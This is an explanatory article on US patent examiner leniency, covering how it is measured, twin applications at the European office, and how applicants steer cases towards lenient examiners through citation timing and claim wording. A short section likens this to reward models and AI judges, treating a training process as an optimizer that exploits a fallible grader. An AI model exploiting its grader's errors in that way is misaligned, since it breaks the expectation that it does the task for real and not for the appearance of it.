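# What studies of patent examiner leniency show about optimizing against individual graders

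## What does a patent examiner decide, and what makes one lenient?

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited period, to stop others from making, selling or using an invention. In the United States, a patent examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides each application. The examiner reads it, searches for earlier work that resembles it, and judges whether the invention meets the conditions of patent law. Thousands of examiners apply the same statute, but some grant patents more readily than colleagues who handle the same kind of invention. Economists call an examiner's tendency to approve applications leniency. Because the result depends partly on the examiner, applicants have a reason to influence who gets their case and to learn what that person tends to accept.

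### From filing to grant or abandonment

The main parts of a patent application are the specification, which describes the invention, and the claims, which define exactly what the applicant wants to own. Applicants must disclose the prior art they know of, meaning earlier patents, publications and other public material that bears on whether the invention is new. Lemley and Sampat note in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* that applicants have no duty to search for it. The examiner therefore runs a separate search.

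The examiner then tests each claim. Under *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, the federal patent statute, an invention must be useful and of a kind that patents can cover, but most of the difficulty lies in two other conditions, novelty and non-obviousness. A claim fails for lack of novelty if the same thing was already public before the filing date. It fails for obviousness if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, given the prior art, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. To assess obviousness, the examiner may combine several earlier documents and has to guess whether they would have made the invention obvious to this hypothetical person.

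Hans Oetiker's application for a hose clamp shows how much judgment this takes. Oetiker already had a patent on a metal clamp, and the new version added a small hook that held the clamp in position before assembly and released by itself when someone tightened it. The examiner cited Oetiker's earlier patent together with a patent on a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothes. The examiner reasoned that garments commonly use hooks, so someone with an unreliable clamp would look to the garment industry for help, and rejected all twenty claims as obvious. The patent office's internal appeal board upheld the rejection on the somewhat different ground that both inventions dealt with a hooking problem. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, considered the same two patents as the examiner and the board and reversed the decision (*In Re Hans Oetiker*, 1992). The judges saw no reason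 why someone trying to fasten a hose would turn to clothing, and thought the examiner had reconstructed the invention with hindsight.

Few applications reach a court. Normally the examiner sends a letter, called an office action, that accepts or rejects the claims. Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (2018) describes a rejection as essentially an invitation to submit a revised application. The applicant can narrow the claims or dispute the examiner's reasoning, but cannot add new matter to the original disclosure. The U.S. Code gives the applicant six months to reply, or less if the office sets a shorter period. The examiner may then allow the application or issue a "final" rejection. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can amend, appeal, pay for continued examination, or file a continuation, which is a later application that claims more from the same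 original disclosure. Because the office cannot close an application by refusing it, the application ends only when the examiner grants it or the applicant abandons it.

Sampat and Williams found that, of 2.95 million applications filed from 2000 to 2010, 62% had been granted by January 2015, about 32% had been abandoned, and the rest were still pending. About 63% went through no more than two rounds of decision and response. Lemley and Sampat found that 82% of successful applications from January 2001 had been rejected at least once before they were granted. So in most cases, the examiner has helped shape the text of the final patent. In *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, Feng and Jaravel (2020) argue that much of an examiner's influence comes from affecting how claims are worded rather than from choosing which patents to grant.

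Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, review estimates of the grant rate that range from under 50% to as high as 97%, largely because researchers disagree about how to count continuations. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and comparisons between examiners make sense only when the same counting rule applies to all of them.

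### The duty to give reasons

Under the novelty section of the U.S. Code, a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of the listed bars applies. Granting is therefore the default, and the office must tell the applicant its grounds for any refusal. The Federal Circuit explained in Oetiker's case that the examiner must present a prima facie case against the application, meaning one strong enough to stand if nobody answers it. Without such a case, the applicant gets the patent. One judge added in a separate opinion that the applicant also wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

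This matters more because examiners have little time. Lemley and Sampat put the average at eighteen hours per application and Frakes and Wasserman at nineteen, spread over several years. In that time, an examiner has to read the application, search the prior art, write the rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often hold an interview with the applicant's lawyer. An examiner who has not found and explained a defect by the end of the allotted time is supposed to grant the patent, even if a disqualifying document exists.

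The way the office measures output may push in the same direction. Examiners earn "counts" towards bonuses and promotion for a first office action and for closing a case by grant or abandonment. They earn nothing for a longer search or a second rejection. Applicants decide whether to abandon, so granting is the only way examiners can close a case themselves, and critics have argued that the system favors granting for this reason. Two examiners could therefore hold identical views about what counts as obvious and still differ in leniency because one searches harder.

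Saying that one examiner decides is also a slight simplification, because senior examiners review the work of junior ones. Junior examiners generally receive authority to sign off on applications alone four to six years after joining. Lemley and Sampat treat the junior examiner, who does most of the work, as the examiner of the case.

### How applications reached examiners before October 2020

Applications were assigned to examiners in two steps. First, a contractor classified the application by comparing its keywords with the office's classification scheme, which had roughly 450 classes and more than 150,000 subclasses. The class determined the art unit, a group of examiners who handle one field of technology. Then a supervisor in that unit chose the examiner. In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2018) counted 590 art units and 12,338 examiners in their data on applications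 filed from late 2000 to 2012. A typical unit had eight to fifteen examiners according to Frakes and Wasserman, and about twenty according to Feng and Jaravel.

The office published no rules for assigning applications to examiners, so Lemley and Sampat sent written questions to roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. The office numbered applications in the order they arrived, so neither applicants nor supervisors could use this method to steer a case to a particular examiner. A minority of supervisors gave the oldest waiting application to the next examiner who finished one. Lemley and Sampat found no evidence in the responses that supervisors judged an application's merits before assigning it.

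Two dozen interviews are thin evidence for an agency of this size, and the administrative records give a more mixed picture. Righi and Simcoe found that chance alone could not explain how applications were distributed among the examiners of an art unit in a given year. Examiners specialized, most clearly in biotechnology, chemistry, mechanical engineering and semiconductors, and less so in computing. Supervisors and examiners told them that knowledge of a technical area was often among the main criteria for assigning applications. However, *Online Appendices for Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (Feng and Jaravel, 2019) reports clear evidence of the last-digit rule. If a unit ignores the digit, each of the ten digits should account for about a tenth of every examiner's cases, but in many units the shares were far too uneven for that. Practice evidently varied from unit to unit, but continuations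 almost always went back to the examiner of the original application.

Matching applications to examiners by expertise makes leniency harder to measure. An examiner who receives applications from the most crowded part of a field will refuse more of them without being stricter than colleagues. Righi and Simcoe found lower grant rates among more specialized examiners, perhaps because specialists are better at finding prior art or because their applications are different. The problem seems limited, however. Righi and Simcoe found no evidence that the broadest or most important applications went to specific examiners, and Feng and Jaravel obtained similar estimates of examiners' effects on granted patents when they relied on last-digit assignment. In October 2020, the patent office moved to an algorithm that matches applications to examiners' past portfolios, according to the Commerce Department's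 Office of Inspector General (2023).

### Measuring leniency

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) defines an examiner's leniency as the share of all applications that he or she would grant. Relative leniency is that rate minus the rate for the art unit. The comparison must be made within one art unit and one year, because grant rates also vary between technologies and over time. If the assignment of firms to lenient examiners is close to random, economists can use leniency to help estimate how a patent affects a firm. For this purpose, they must leave the application under study out of the calculation.

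Suppose an art unit has three examiners, and an application for a valve goes to one of them, Adams. The unit's other decisions for the year, with invented numbers, are as follows.

| Examiner | Other applications | Grants | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Baker | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Chen | 40 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Whole unit | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Adams's leave-one-out grant rate is 75%. The unit's is 60%, so for the valve application her relative leniency is 15 percentage points.

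If the valve application is included, Adams's grant rate is 16 out of 21, or 76%, if she grants it, and 15 out of 21, or 71%, if the applicant gives up after a rejection. She looks about five points more lenient when the valve is a good one, even though her habits are the same. A researcher using such rates would find that strong applications tend to have lenient examiners, simply because each application counts toward its own examiner's rate. The problem is much worse with small caseloads. If an examiner had four other applications and granted three of them, her rate would be 60% or 80% depending on a single case. Such caseloads are common. In Feng and Jaravel's data, the median examiner received 19 applications in a year, excluding continuations, and a quarter received five or fewer.

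The unit's average must also exclude the valve, which is easier to overlook. Otherwise, a grant puts the average at 60.4% and an abandonment puts it at 59.4%, so Adams looks a point stricter when the valve is good. The effect is small here, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that an established estimator has this flaw, and that in studies with many art units and years the bias can be comparable to that from leaving the case in the examiner's own average.

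Even a clean measure of leniency reduces an examiner to one number, which would be enough if all examiners ranked applications in the same order and differed only in their threshold for granting. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this unlikely for patents, since examiners probably give different weights to novelty, usefulness and nonobviousness, and less skilled ones make more mistakes. Two examiners could each grant 60% of applications and disagree about many of them. As for why some grant more than others, Lemley and Sampat found that longer-serving examiners cite less prior art and grant more often. Frakes and Wasserman report that the year an examiner was hired has a lasting effect on their grant rate, which they connect with the training and attitudes towards granting at the time.

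An examiner's leniency doesn't show whether the examiner's decisions are correct. Adams may be right and Baker too harsh, or Adams may be too lenient, and their grant rates can't show which is true. An individual error is a departure from the correct verdict that is specific to one examiner, such as one caused by a fondness for a certain style of claim. A shared error is one that most examiners make. Suppose that none of the three examiners reads Japanese, and each would miss the same Japanese publication that should block a patent. Any of them would grant the patent, and relative leniency would not reveal the error because it subtracts the unit's average.

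### Reward models and AI judges

Developers of AI systems also depend on fallible graders. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade outputs, for training or evaluation. Either can replace human verdicts that would be slow or expensive to get, and either can make errors, whether its own or ones it shares with other models. A patent applicant gets a handful of replies over several years from a person who may become suspicious, while a training run can collect a vast number of scores from a grader that never changes. But the applicant and the training process are both optimizers, because each adjusts the work to raise its chance of approval. The question in both cases is what an optimizer learns when one fallible grader decides.

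## How much do examiners differ, and are patents from lenient ones weaker?

An applicant can gain from having a particular examiner only if other examiners would have treated the application differently. Researchers can't observe this directly because the patent office gives each application to one examiner, so they compare how different examiners handle large numbers of similar applications. These comparisons show wide gaps in how often examiners grant patents, how much earlier work they cite and how much rewriting they demand. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the examiners and how much from their caseloads, and harder still to show that lenient examiners are making mistakes.

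### Grants, searches and rewritten claims

In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2002), Cockburn, Kortum and Stern started with 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had ruled on between 1997 and 2000. They identified each patent's primary examiner, who had the authority to sign it off, and gathered statistics on that person's whole examining history. The examiners varied widely in years of service, output and how often later patents cited the ones they had examined. According to Lemley and Sampat, the study also estimated examiner fixed effects. This method gives each examiner a separate term in a regression and checks how much that improves predictions of the patents' characteristics. The examiner terms explained a significant part of the variation, and Cockburn and colleagues concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners."

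A study of leniency has to begin with applications, because patents alone don't show how often an examiner refuses. Lemley and Sampat collected 9,960 applications filed in January 2001 and followed them until June 2008, by which time 72% had become patents. The applications went to 2,797 examiners, of whom about a third had almost no experience and more than a quarter had at least eight years. The estimates in this table compare examiners within the same art unit.

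| Examiner's years at the office | Grant rate | Share of grants with no earlier rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited, per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66.3% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 72.0% | 16.5% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 | 77.3% | 21.6% | 5.6 |
| 8 or more | 77.5% | 23.8% | 4.8 |

Lemley and Sampat think it more likely that senior examiners do less work on each case than that they are quicker to see what is patentable and steer the applicant towards it. If they were steering applicants, their extra grants should follow a negotiation, but the share of grants with no negotiation more than doubles with experience. Lemley and Sampat could not establish why senior examiners would do less work. Possible reasons are that they have to process more cases in the same hours, that nobody reviews their work once they have signing authority, and that their technical knowledge may be out of date. *Is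 the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) studies the time pressure separately. Lemley and Sampat could largely rule out that strict examiners leave the office early, because those who had left by the end of 2006 had granted at the same rate as equally experienced colleagues who stayed. But they studied a single month of applications, so they couldn't tell whether people grow lenient over a career or the office hired more lenient people in earlier years.

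Examiners differ in more than experience. In the same data, the art unit accounts for 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cites, and the art unit and the examiner's identity together account for 53%. Both figures are corrected for the number of terms in the regression, but they are still rough because the data contain fewer than three patents per examiner on average.

Examiners also influence what a granted patent covers. Lichtman, in *Rethinking Prosecution History Estoppel* (2004), compared applicants' original claims with those in the final patent. He took some 300,000 published applications and kept the almost 20,000 in which one application had led to one patent. For each pair, he counted the distinct words added to or removed from the claims and divided by the number of distinct words in the original. If claims with a vocabulary of 100 words lose 8 and gain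 12, the score is 0.20. He then compared examiners within ten technology classes, using only the 122 who had at least ten patents in the data.

The scores differed between examiners by more than chance would explain in eight of the ten classes. On average, the gap between an examiner at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th was 66% of the class's mean score. It was 159% in internal combustion engines and 16% in one class of electrical devices. Lichtman misreads the 66% as the part of the score that the examiner's identity determines. It measures the gap between two examiners, not the share of variation that examiners explain. He also warns that the estimates are imprecise. With around nineteen patents per examiner, some of the spread must be noise. Still, an applicant in most of these classes could expect noticeably more rewriting from one examiner than from another.

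Shine Tu's statistics cover the most examiners and need the most careful reading. *Luck/Unluck of the Draw* (2012) calculated an "allowance rate" by dividing the number of patents an examiner had granted by the examiner's years of service. In mechanical engineering, about 200 of more than 1,700 examiners granted over fifty patents a year each and produced more than half of the field's patents, while some 300 junior examiners granted fewer than five a year each and produced 0.35%. Because the rate doesn't count refusals, an examiner with a large caseload will look lenient and a slow one will look strict. Tu acknowledged the problem in *Bigger and Better Patent Examiner Statistics* (2018) and replaced the rate with the number of office actions an examiner writes for each patent granted.

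Across 9,535 examiners with open cases in June 2017, most wrote fewer than four office actions per grant, but some wrote more than ten. This new ratio accounts for effort spent on applications that never become patents, but it does not separate the examiner's effect from that of the technology. Most examiners with a ratio below one worked on semiconductors and electrical systems, while most of those above ten worked in e-commerce or chemical engineering. Two neighbouring groups within biotechnology had very different ratios, but they too handled different classes of invention. Tu interprets the spread as a sign that examiners may be applying the rules inconsistently. Tu may be right, but the comparisons within art units are much better evidence of inconsistency.

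### What non-random assignment can and cannot explain

Differences in the applications examiners receive could still explain some of these gaps, because supervisors do not assign applications at random. Using 2.7 million applications, Righi and Simcoe tested whether the applications from one technology subclass were spread randomly among the examiners in each art unit and year. If assignment were random, about 1% of the tests would fail at the 1% significance level, but more than a quarter did. The failure rate was 59% in chemical and materials engineering and 2% in computer architecture and software, so assignment is close to random in some fields but far from it in others.

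Uneven assignment distorts comparisons of leniency only if some examiners get a larger share of applications that deserve a patent. Nobody has a direct measure of that. Righi and Simcoe used two rough substitutes: the number of related applications, which tends to rise with an invention's value, and the length of the first claim, since shorter claims are usually broader. In chemistry, claim length differed between examiners by more than chance in 33% of tests, but in only 7% when they compared applications in the same subclass. Most of the imbalance therefore came from examiners' specialties. Across all fields, between 3% and 18% of the tests on the two measures still showed differences after this adjustment, so some imbalance remained. Even within one subclass, applications with similar wording or from the same company were also more likely to reach the same examiner.

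The imbalance nevertheless looks too small to account for the differences between examiners. Economists often use an examiner's leniency to predict whether an application will succeed. When Righi and Simcoe added the subclass to such a prediction, the estimated influence of leniency changed by only 5% to 10%. Examiners who were one standard deviation more specialized had grant rates only three percentage points lower on average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked whether examiner leniency was related to eight characteristics of 32,514 first applications by startups, such as the firm's earlier venture funding. Seven showed no significant relationship. The exception was a broad technology group, as expected if examiners specialize.

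The experience effect also holds up well. Assignment could produce it only if supervisors recognized the strongest applications on arrival and gave them to their most senior examiners. Lemley and Sampat found no sign of this in the length of applications or in the number of countries where applicants had filed. If supervisors did sort cases, they would probably give the difficult ones to senior examiners. Lichtman worried about this and repeated his analysis without the junior examiners. The average gap between examiners rose slightly, to 75% of the mean.

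So the conclusions that examiners in the same art unit differ in leniency, and that leniency is linked to experience, still hold. An individual chemistry examiner's grant rate is a much less reliable measure of that examiner's strictness, because it may partly reflect the chemistry in the applications. Estimates of a patent's effect on its owner that rely on examiner leniency are also fragile. Sithole (2026), in *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs*, ran one such analysis on US patent data three times, changing only the adjustment for technology and other features of the application. The estimated effect of a grant ranged from 0.042 to 0.129.

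### Strictness and taste

A grant rate doesn't show whether two examiners rank applications in the same order. Suppose Adams and Baker review the same four applications, and Adams would grant three and Baker two. Baker's two could both be among Adams's three, or they could include the one Adams would reject.

| Application | Adams | Baker, if the ranking is the same | Baker, if the ranking differs |
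|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | grants | grants | grants |
| Pump | grants | grants | refuses |
| Seal | grants | refuses | refuses |
| Nozzle | refuses | refuses | grants |
| Grant rate | 75% | 50% | 50% |

If the two examiners rank the applications the same way, they disagree only about the seal, and Baker, the stricter one, grants nothing that Adams would refuse. Economists call this pairwise monotonicity, meaning that the more lenient of two examiners grants everything the stricter one does. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a result by the economist Edward Vytlacil showing that this condition is equivalent to a common ranking with different cutoffs. If they rank the applications differently, the examiners disagree about three of them, although both grant rates are unchanged. The nozzle's owner would then do better with Baker.

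Average monotonicity is a weaker condition. It requires that, for every application, the examiners who would grant it have a higher average grant rate than those who would refuse it. With only two examiners, it is the same as the pairwise condition, and the nozzle violates both because Baker, who grants it, has a rate of 50%, while Adams, who refuses it, has a rate of 75%. If a third examiner, Davis, would refuse all four applications, and all three examiners have equal caseloads, the nozzle meets the average condition. Adams at 75% and Davis at 0% both refuse it, and their average of 37.5% is below Baker's 50%. The other three applications also meet the condition, so average monotonicity holds for the group even though Adams and Baker still disagree about the pump and the nozzle.

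Different thresholds can't explain that disagreement. Adams grants the pump and refuses the nozzle, and Baker does the reverse. If only the pump deserves a patent, Baker is wrong about both inventions, and if only the nozzle does, Adams is. If both deserve patents, or neither does, each examiner is wrong about a different invention. Making Baker more generous would not bring the two into agreement, because any cutoff on Baker's ranking that lets in the pump also lets in the nozzle. At least one examiner must be responding to something other than merit, and the other does not respond to it in the same way, which makes this an individual error. A difference in thresholds also means that one examiner is wrong about the seal, but the office could remove that error by moving one examiner's cutoff.

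It is unclear how common such reversals are among patent examiners, because two examiners almost never judge the same case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues expect them, citing evidence from other professions. Among radiologists, differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in leniency, and less skilled radiologists make mistakes that disturb the ranking. Reversals are easier to observe in courts where panels of judges decide cases together. Henrik Sigstad found that these judges often violate the pairwise condition, but seldom badly enough to distort economists' estimates much. For patents, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could test average monotonicity only indirectly. The startup applications passed, but the test would probably catch only gross violations, and the example of Adams, Baker and Davis shows how much examiners can disagree even when average monotonicity holds.

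In *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, Schuster (2023) measured separately how readily examiners reject applications for lack of novelty and for obviousness. He found some evidence that experienced examiners differ less from one another on novelty than newer examiners do, but more on obviousness. This hints that strictness is not a single trait, since the differences would then presumably grow or shrink together. Obviousness also leaves more room for personal judgment than novelty does, so examiners may become firmer in their differing views of it as they gain experience.

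### Patents in court

Grant rates can't show whether lenient examiners' patents are weaker, meaning less likely to meet the conditions of patent law. Researchers need a judgment from someone other than the examiner, such as a court's ruling on validity, but the evidence from courts is mostly inconclusive.

*Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* reports no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected the chance that the Federal Circuit would find a patent invalid. This doesn't fit the view that experienced examiners let through bad patents. But 182 cases are too few to reliably detect anything except a large effect, and the cases are far from typical. Owners sue over only a small fraction of patents, and the two sides can settle when the outcome looks clear, so a patent that everybody recognizes as worthless may never reach an appeals court, whoever granted it.

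The study found that examiners whose patents attract more citations were more likely to have a patent struck down. Those examiners may be allowing broad claims, which many later inventions overlap with and challengers can attack more easily. But citations also depend on how active a field is, so we can't tell from this finding which examiners are lenient.

After adjusting for other characteristics, Schuster found that patents from examiners who seldom reject for lack of novelty or for obviousness tend to be broader. Their owners are more willing to pay the fees that keep them in force, and the owner's share price rises more when the patent issues. These patents are therefore not "weak" in the sense of being worth little. A patent that covers more than its owner invented can be valuable because rivals have to avoid it or pay for a licence, but a court can also strike it down for that excess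 breadth. A patent's value therefore does not show whether the examiner was right to grant it.

### Twin applications in Europe

Many inventors apply to patent the same invention in the United States and at the European Patent Office (EPO). These twin applications come closer to a second opinion than litigation does, because they include inventions that one or both offices rejected. Lemley and Sampat found European twins for 2,731 of the US applications in their sample that had reached a final decision.

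| Result in Europe by June 2008 | Applications | Granted in the United States | US grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 1,271 | 1,143 | 90% |
| Refused | 869 | 525 | 60% |
| Pending | 591 | 512 | 87% |

The US patent office and the European Patent Office (EPO) clearly respond to some of the same qualities, but the US office still granted three-fifths of the applications that the EPO refused. Experienced and inexperienced US examiners hardly differed on inventions that the EPO had granted. Newcomers granted 89% of these and examiners with at least eight years' experience granted about 92%, a gap well within the margin of error. On inventions that the EPO had refused, newcomers granted 54%, examiners with five to seven years' experience granted 71%, and those with eight or more granted 65%. The additional patents from experienced examiners therefore came mostly from applications that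 the EPO had refused.

This pattern looks more like a difference in strictness than in taste. If the EPO's decision is even a rough guide to merit, experienced examiners were applying a lower standard and granting weaker applications. But the pattern describes groups, and hundreds of examiners with clashing tastes could produce the same averages because their individual errors would largely cancel out.

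Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimate how often the EPO approved startup applications whose US result depended on the choice of examiner. Their method recovers the average characteristics of these applications without identifying individual ones. The EPO had approved 37% of all the startup applications that also went to Europe, but only an estimated 20% of those whose US result depended on the examiner. If the estimate is right, about 80% of the patents granted only because the US examiner was lenient went to inventions without European approval. However, the estimate has a standard error of almost ten percentage points, and its difference from 37% is not statistically significant.

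Schuster reaches the strongest conclusion. He treats the European result as correct and finds that strict US examiners match it more often than lenient ones, both when granting and when refusing. If strict examiners ranked applications the same way as lenient ones and only set a higher cutoff, they would wrongly grant fewer bad applications but wrongly refuse more good ones. Doing better on both suggests that they are also more accurate, perhaps because they search harder. If so, lenient examiners make some errors that a higher cutoff alone would not remove.

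Lei and Wright (2009), in *Rational Ignorance or Pro-"Customer" Tilt?*, also used twins, but to study whether US examiners fail to notice that an application is weak, or notice and grant it anyway because the office's rules favor applicants. For US patents with European twins, they measured the fraction of relevant prior art that the US examiner had missed, and found that it helped predict whether the EPO granted the twin. So how US examiners search is related to how strong the application is. To the extent that examiners recognize weak applications and grant them anyway because of the rules, they make the same errors, and an applicant would benefit from those errors under almost any examiner.

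### Is the EPO a suitable reference grader?

A reference grader is a more trusted grader whose verdicts are used to check the results. The EPO has advantages in this role because it employs different examiners and does not depend on the American system of counts and promotions. An inventor who draws a lenient examiner in the United States won't necessarily draw one in Europe. Lemley and Sampat still declined to call the EPO's decisions a gold standard, noting that critics accuse it of laxity too. Schuster, like others who use the method, does call them a gold standard.

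The comparison works even if EPO examiners make many mistakes, as long as those mistakes are unrelated to who examined the American twin. Such mistakes will make both lenient and strict US examiners appear less accurate than they are, and will usually shrink the gap between them, but the better group should still appear more accurate.

A consistent European bias is more damaging. If the EPO refused a tenth of all sound inventions for some bad reason, a US examiner who made the same mistake would score higher against it than one who judged those inventions correctly. Strict examiners could look accurate just because the EPO is strict. The law also differs. European law excludes computer programs as such, for example, so a correct refusal there may be poor evidence that an American examiner should have refused. Applicants also amend their claims separately in each office, and the version an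 American examiner allowed may be narrower than the one that failed in Europe.

Applicants often drop a European application because they have run out of money or lost interest in the market, not because the EPO has refused it. Lemley and Sampat gathered data on withdrawals, but their results have no separate category for them, so the refusals presumably include some. An inventor who gives up after meeting a strict examiner in the United States may well abandon the European application too, and the EPO would then appear to have agreed with that examiner even though it never decided the case.

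As one check on random assignment, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested whether inventions that happened to reach a lenient US examiner did better in Europe. The estimated effect of a US grant on European approval was close to zero, at 1.3 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 42 points in either direction. Only a tenth of the startups' applications had a recorded European result, too few to rule out even a large effect. Applicants also choose which inventions to file abroad. About a third of the applications that Lemley and Sampat considered for matching had a European counterpart, and results from those may not hold for the rest.

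Despite these limits, EPO decisions can help rank US examiners against one another, and on that evidence the additional patents from lenient examiners are probably weaker on average. They can't establish how many US patents are invalid, and they are least informative about errors that both offices make. If both offices grant a patent because they missed the same Japanese publication, the twin study will count both decisions as correct.

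## How do applicants influence which examiner they get?

Patent applicants can't choose their examiner, but they write the documents that the patent office uses to assign the case. Before October 2020, a contractor classified each application, which determined its art unit, and a supervisor in that unit picked the examiner. Applicants could try to influence the classification through their wording, and some also seem to have tried to influence the supervisor through the earlier patents they cited. Both are forms of grader selection, which means raising the chance of approval by influencing which grader takes the case. Patent owners had a more direct way to do this for a time, when they could get a particular federal judge in Texas by suing in the right town.

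### Holding back citations

Applicants make their required disclosure of prior art in an information disclosure statement. They can file one at the start, before the patent office has chosen an examiner, and add others afterwards as they learn of more documents. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?*, argue that firms take advantage of this timing.

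The patents an application cites could plausibly influence who examines it where supervisors match applications to expertise, because an examiner who has already handled a cited patent probably knows the subject. Suppose a firm has a new valve and must disclose two earlier patents, one examined by Adams, who is lenient, and the other by Baker, who is strict. The firm can find out who examined each one because every US patent names its examiner on the front page. In its first disclosure statement, it cites only the patent Adams examined. The supervisor notices the link and gives Adams the application. The firm then cites the other patent in a second statement, so the office has both citations, but the second arrives too late to bring the case to Baker.

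Barber and Diestre call this examiner-shopping, and they looked for it in 9,763 US applications from 2000 to 2006. Firms were more likely to cite patents handled by lenient examiners in the original statement and to leave patents handled by tough ones for later. The abstract doesn't give the size of this difference, and in a sample this large even a slight tendency could be statistically significant. So the finding is good evidence that the pattern exists, but not of how common the tactic is.

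The pattern appeared mainly among firms that had a lot to gain and little to lose. Some of them faced patent thickets, fields where many companies hold overlapping patents and each new product risks infringing several. These firms were also developing technologies that mattered greatly to their strategy. The risk comes later, because lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which are more likely to end up in court and to fail there. Barber and Diestre found that firms shopped for examiners mainly in fields with relatively little litigation, where this risk matters less. They argue that weak patents then accumulate in these fields because few people challenge them, which makes the thickets denser.

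Late citations can also have innocent causes. Firms often learn of more documents after filing, for example when a foreign patent office searches the same invention. If strict examiners tend to work in crowded areas of a field, a firm's first search could easily miss more of the patents they handled, and those citations would arrive late even if the firm wasn't trying to avoid anyone. This would also predict more late citations in thickets, which are crowded by definition. Firms that expect to end up in court have good reason to search thoroughly before filing, which might account for the litigation result. Barber and Diestre's explanation has the advantage of needing only one motive, while this one needs several separate assumptions, but we can't tell from a citation's timing why the firm delayed it.

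Looking at art units that assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number would help to separate the two explanations, because citations could not affect who got the case there. The office's records should reveal many of these units. If firms delayed citing strict examiners' patents just as often in them, either the firms didn't know how the unit assigned its work or the delay had another cause. Barber and Diestre's evidence is that firms try to get lenient examiners, but the attempt could work only where supervisors considered expertise when assigning applications.

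Delaying a citation probably does the firm little harm during examination. Patent law assumes that examiners use the prior art applicants submit, but Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, found that examiners ignore almost all of it. Hiding damaging documents is therefore less likely to be the main reason firms delay citations, since the examiner would probably have ignored those documents anyway. A citation could still affect which examiner the firm gets.

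### Wording an application for an art unit

Targeted drafting means wording a patent application so that the contractor who classifies it will choose a class that the office sends to a favorable art unit. According to LexisNexis, which sells software and advice for this purpose, the rules for choosing a class were complicated but fixed, so a drafter could hope to predict the result.

Patent attorneys describe several ways to influence which examiner they get. The law firm Harness IP (2017) says that if an invention involves both hardware and software, putting a set of hardware claims first and the pure software claims second or third may send the application to a unit that examines hardware. A commenter on IPWatchdog, a news site for patent lawyers, reported copying an art unit's description word for word into the part of the application that states its field. Another advised colleagues to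 check the art unit number on the filing receipt and consider rewriting and refiling the application if the unit was unfavorable.

Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* traces the idea to Alexander Graham Bell, who filed his telephone application on February 14, 1876 under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy" and had his patent three weeks later. The federal government later sued to cancel the patent, alleging that Bell had deliberately used vague terms so that the examiners would take the invention for a mere improvement to the telegraph, and that they therefore never searched for earlier work on transmitting speech. In *United States v. American Bell Telephone Co* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these allegations were serious enough to void the patent if the government could prove them. The Court did not decide whether they were true, and the patent survived.

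Bell is a weaker precedent than Crouch suggests. The government complained that the title kept the examiners from searching in the right place, which is different from getting a more generous examiner. It also alleged that Bell first transmitted speech on March 10, three days after the patent was granted. If that is right, he has a partial defense, because he had no working telephone to put in the title. However, the complaint does identify a risk of targeted drafting unrelated to leniency, since an application that goes to the wrong specialists may be assigned to an examiner who doesn't know the relevant prior art.

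### Predicting the art unit from a draft

Several companies sell predictions of where the patent office will send a draft application. LexisNexis offers a keyword-based program called Tech Center Navigator. It also offers reports in which specialists from the contractor Serco, who have experience assigning art units, review a draft and suggest small changes. Juristat's *Alice's Favorite Class* advertises a program that predicts an application's class and art unit, and warns customers that they can lose part of what they wanted to claim by changing words. These vendors' descriptions are good evidence of what attorneys can buy, but not that the products work.

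An application's text could plausibly predict how it is routed, because the office classifies that text. According to *Recent Developments in AI and USPTO Open Data* (2022), the office had trained an AI system on annotated patents to do part of its classification. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) suggests that researchers could use its data to predict the individual examiner from an application's text and records, on the grounds that examiners often focus on very narrow fields. It reports no results for this task.

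A small published trial gives some idea of what the software does. In March 2019, the Federal Circuit ruled that a charging station for electric cars was too abstract to patent, but in June 2020 the patent office granted a patent on another charging station.

 

In IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*, a patent commentator wrote several versions of a claim to a charging method and ran them through LexisNexis's Pathways software, which estimates which art units are most likely to receive a text and gives each unit's allowance rate.

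| Version of the claim | Likeliest art units, with the program's confidence |
|---|---|
| Detailed: sensors check that the parts are aligned, and the station converts power to radio waves above a stated frequency | 82.1% allowance (52% confidence); 81.6% (14%) |
| Shorter: no alignment check and no stated frequency | 81.17% allowance (52% confidence); 82.1% (14%); third, a business-method unit nearly 40 points lower |
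| The shorter claim plus a step that bills the user | Business-method units |

The billing step makes the third claim narrower than the second, so anything that makes the second new and non-obvious also applies to the third. On those two conditions, the third should be at least as easy to grant. But the program sent the third claim, not the second, to the business-method units, which handle inventions in finance and commerce. By contrast, removing most of the technical detail changed the allowance rate of the most likely unit by less than one percentage point.

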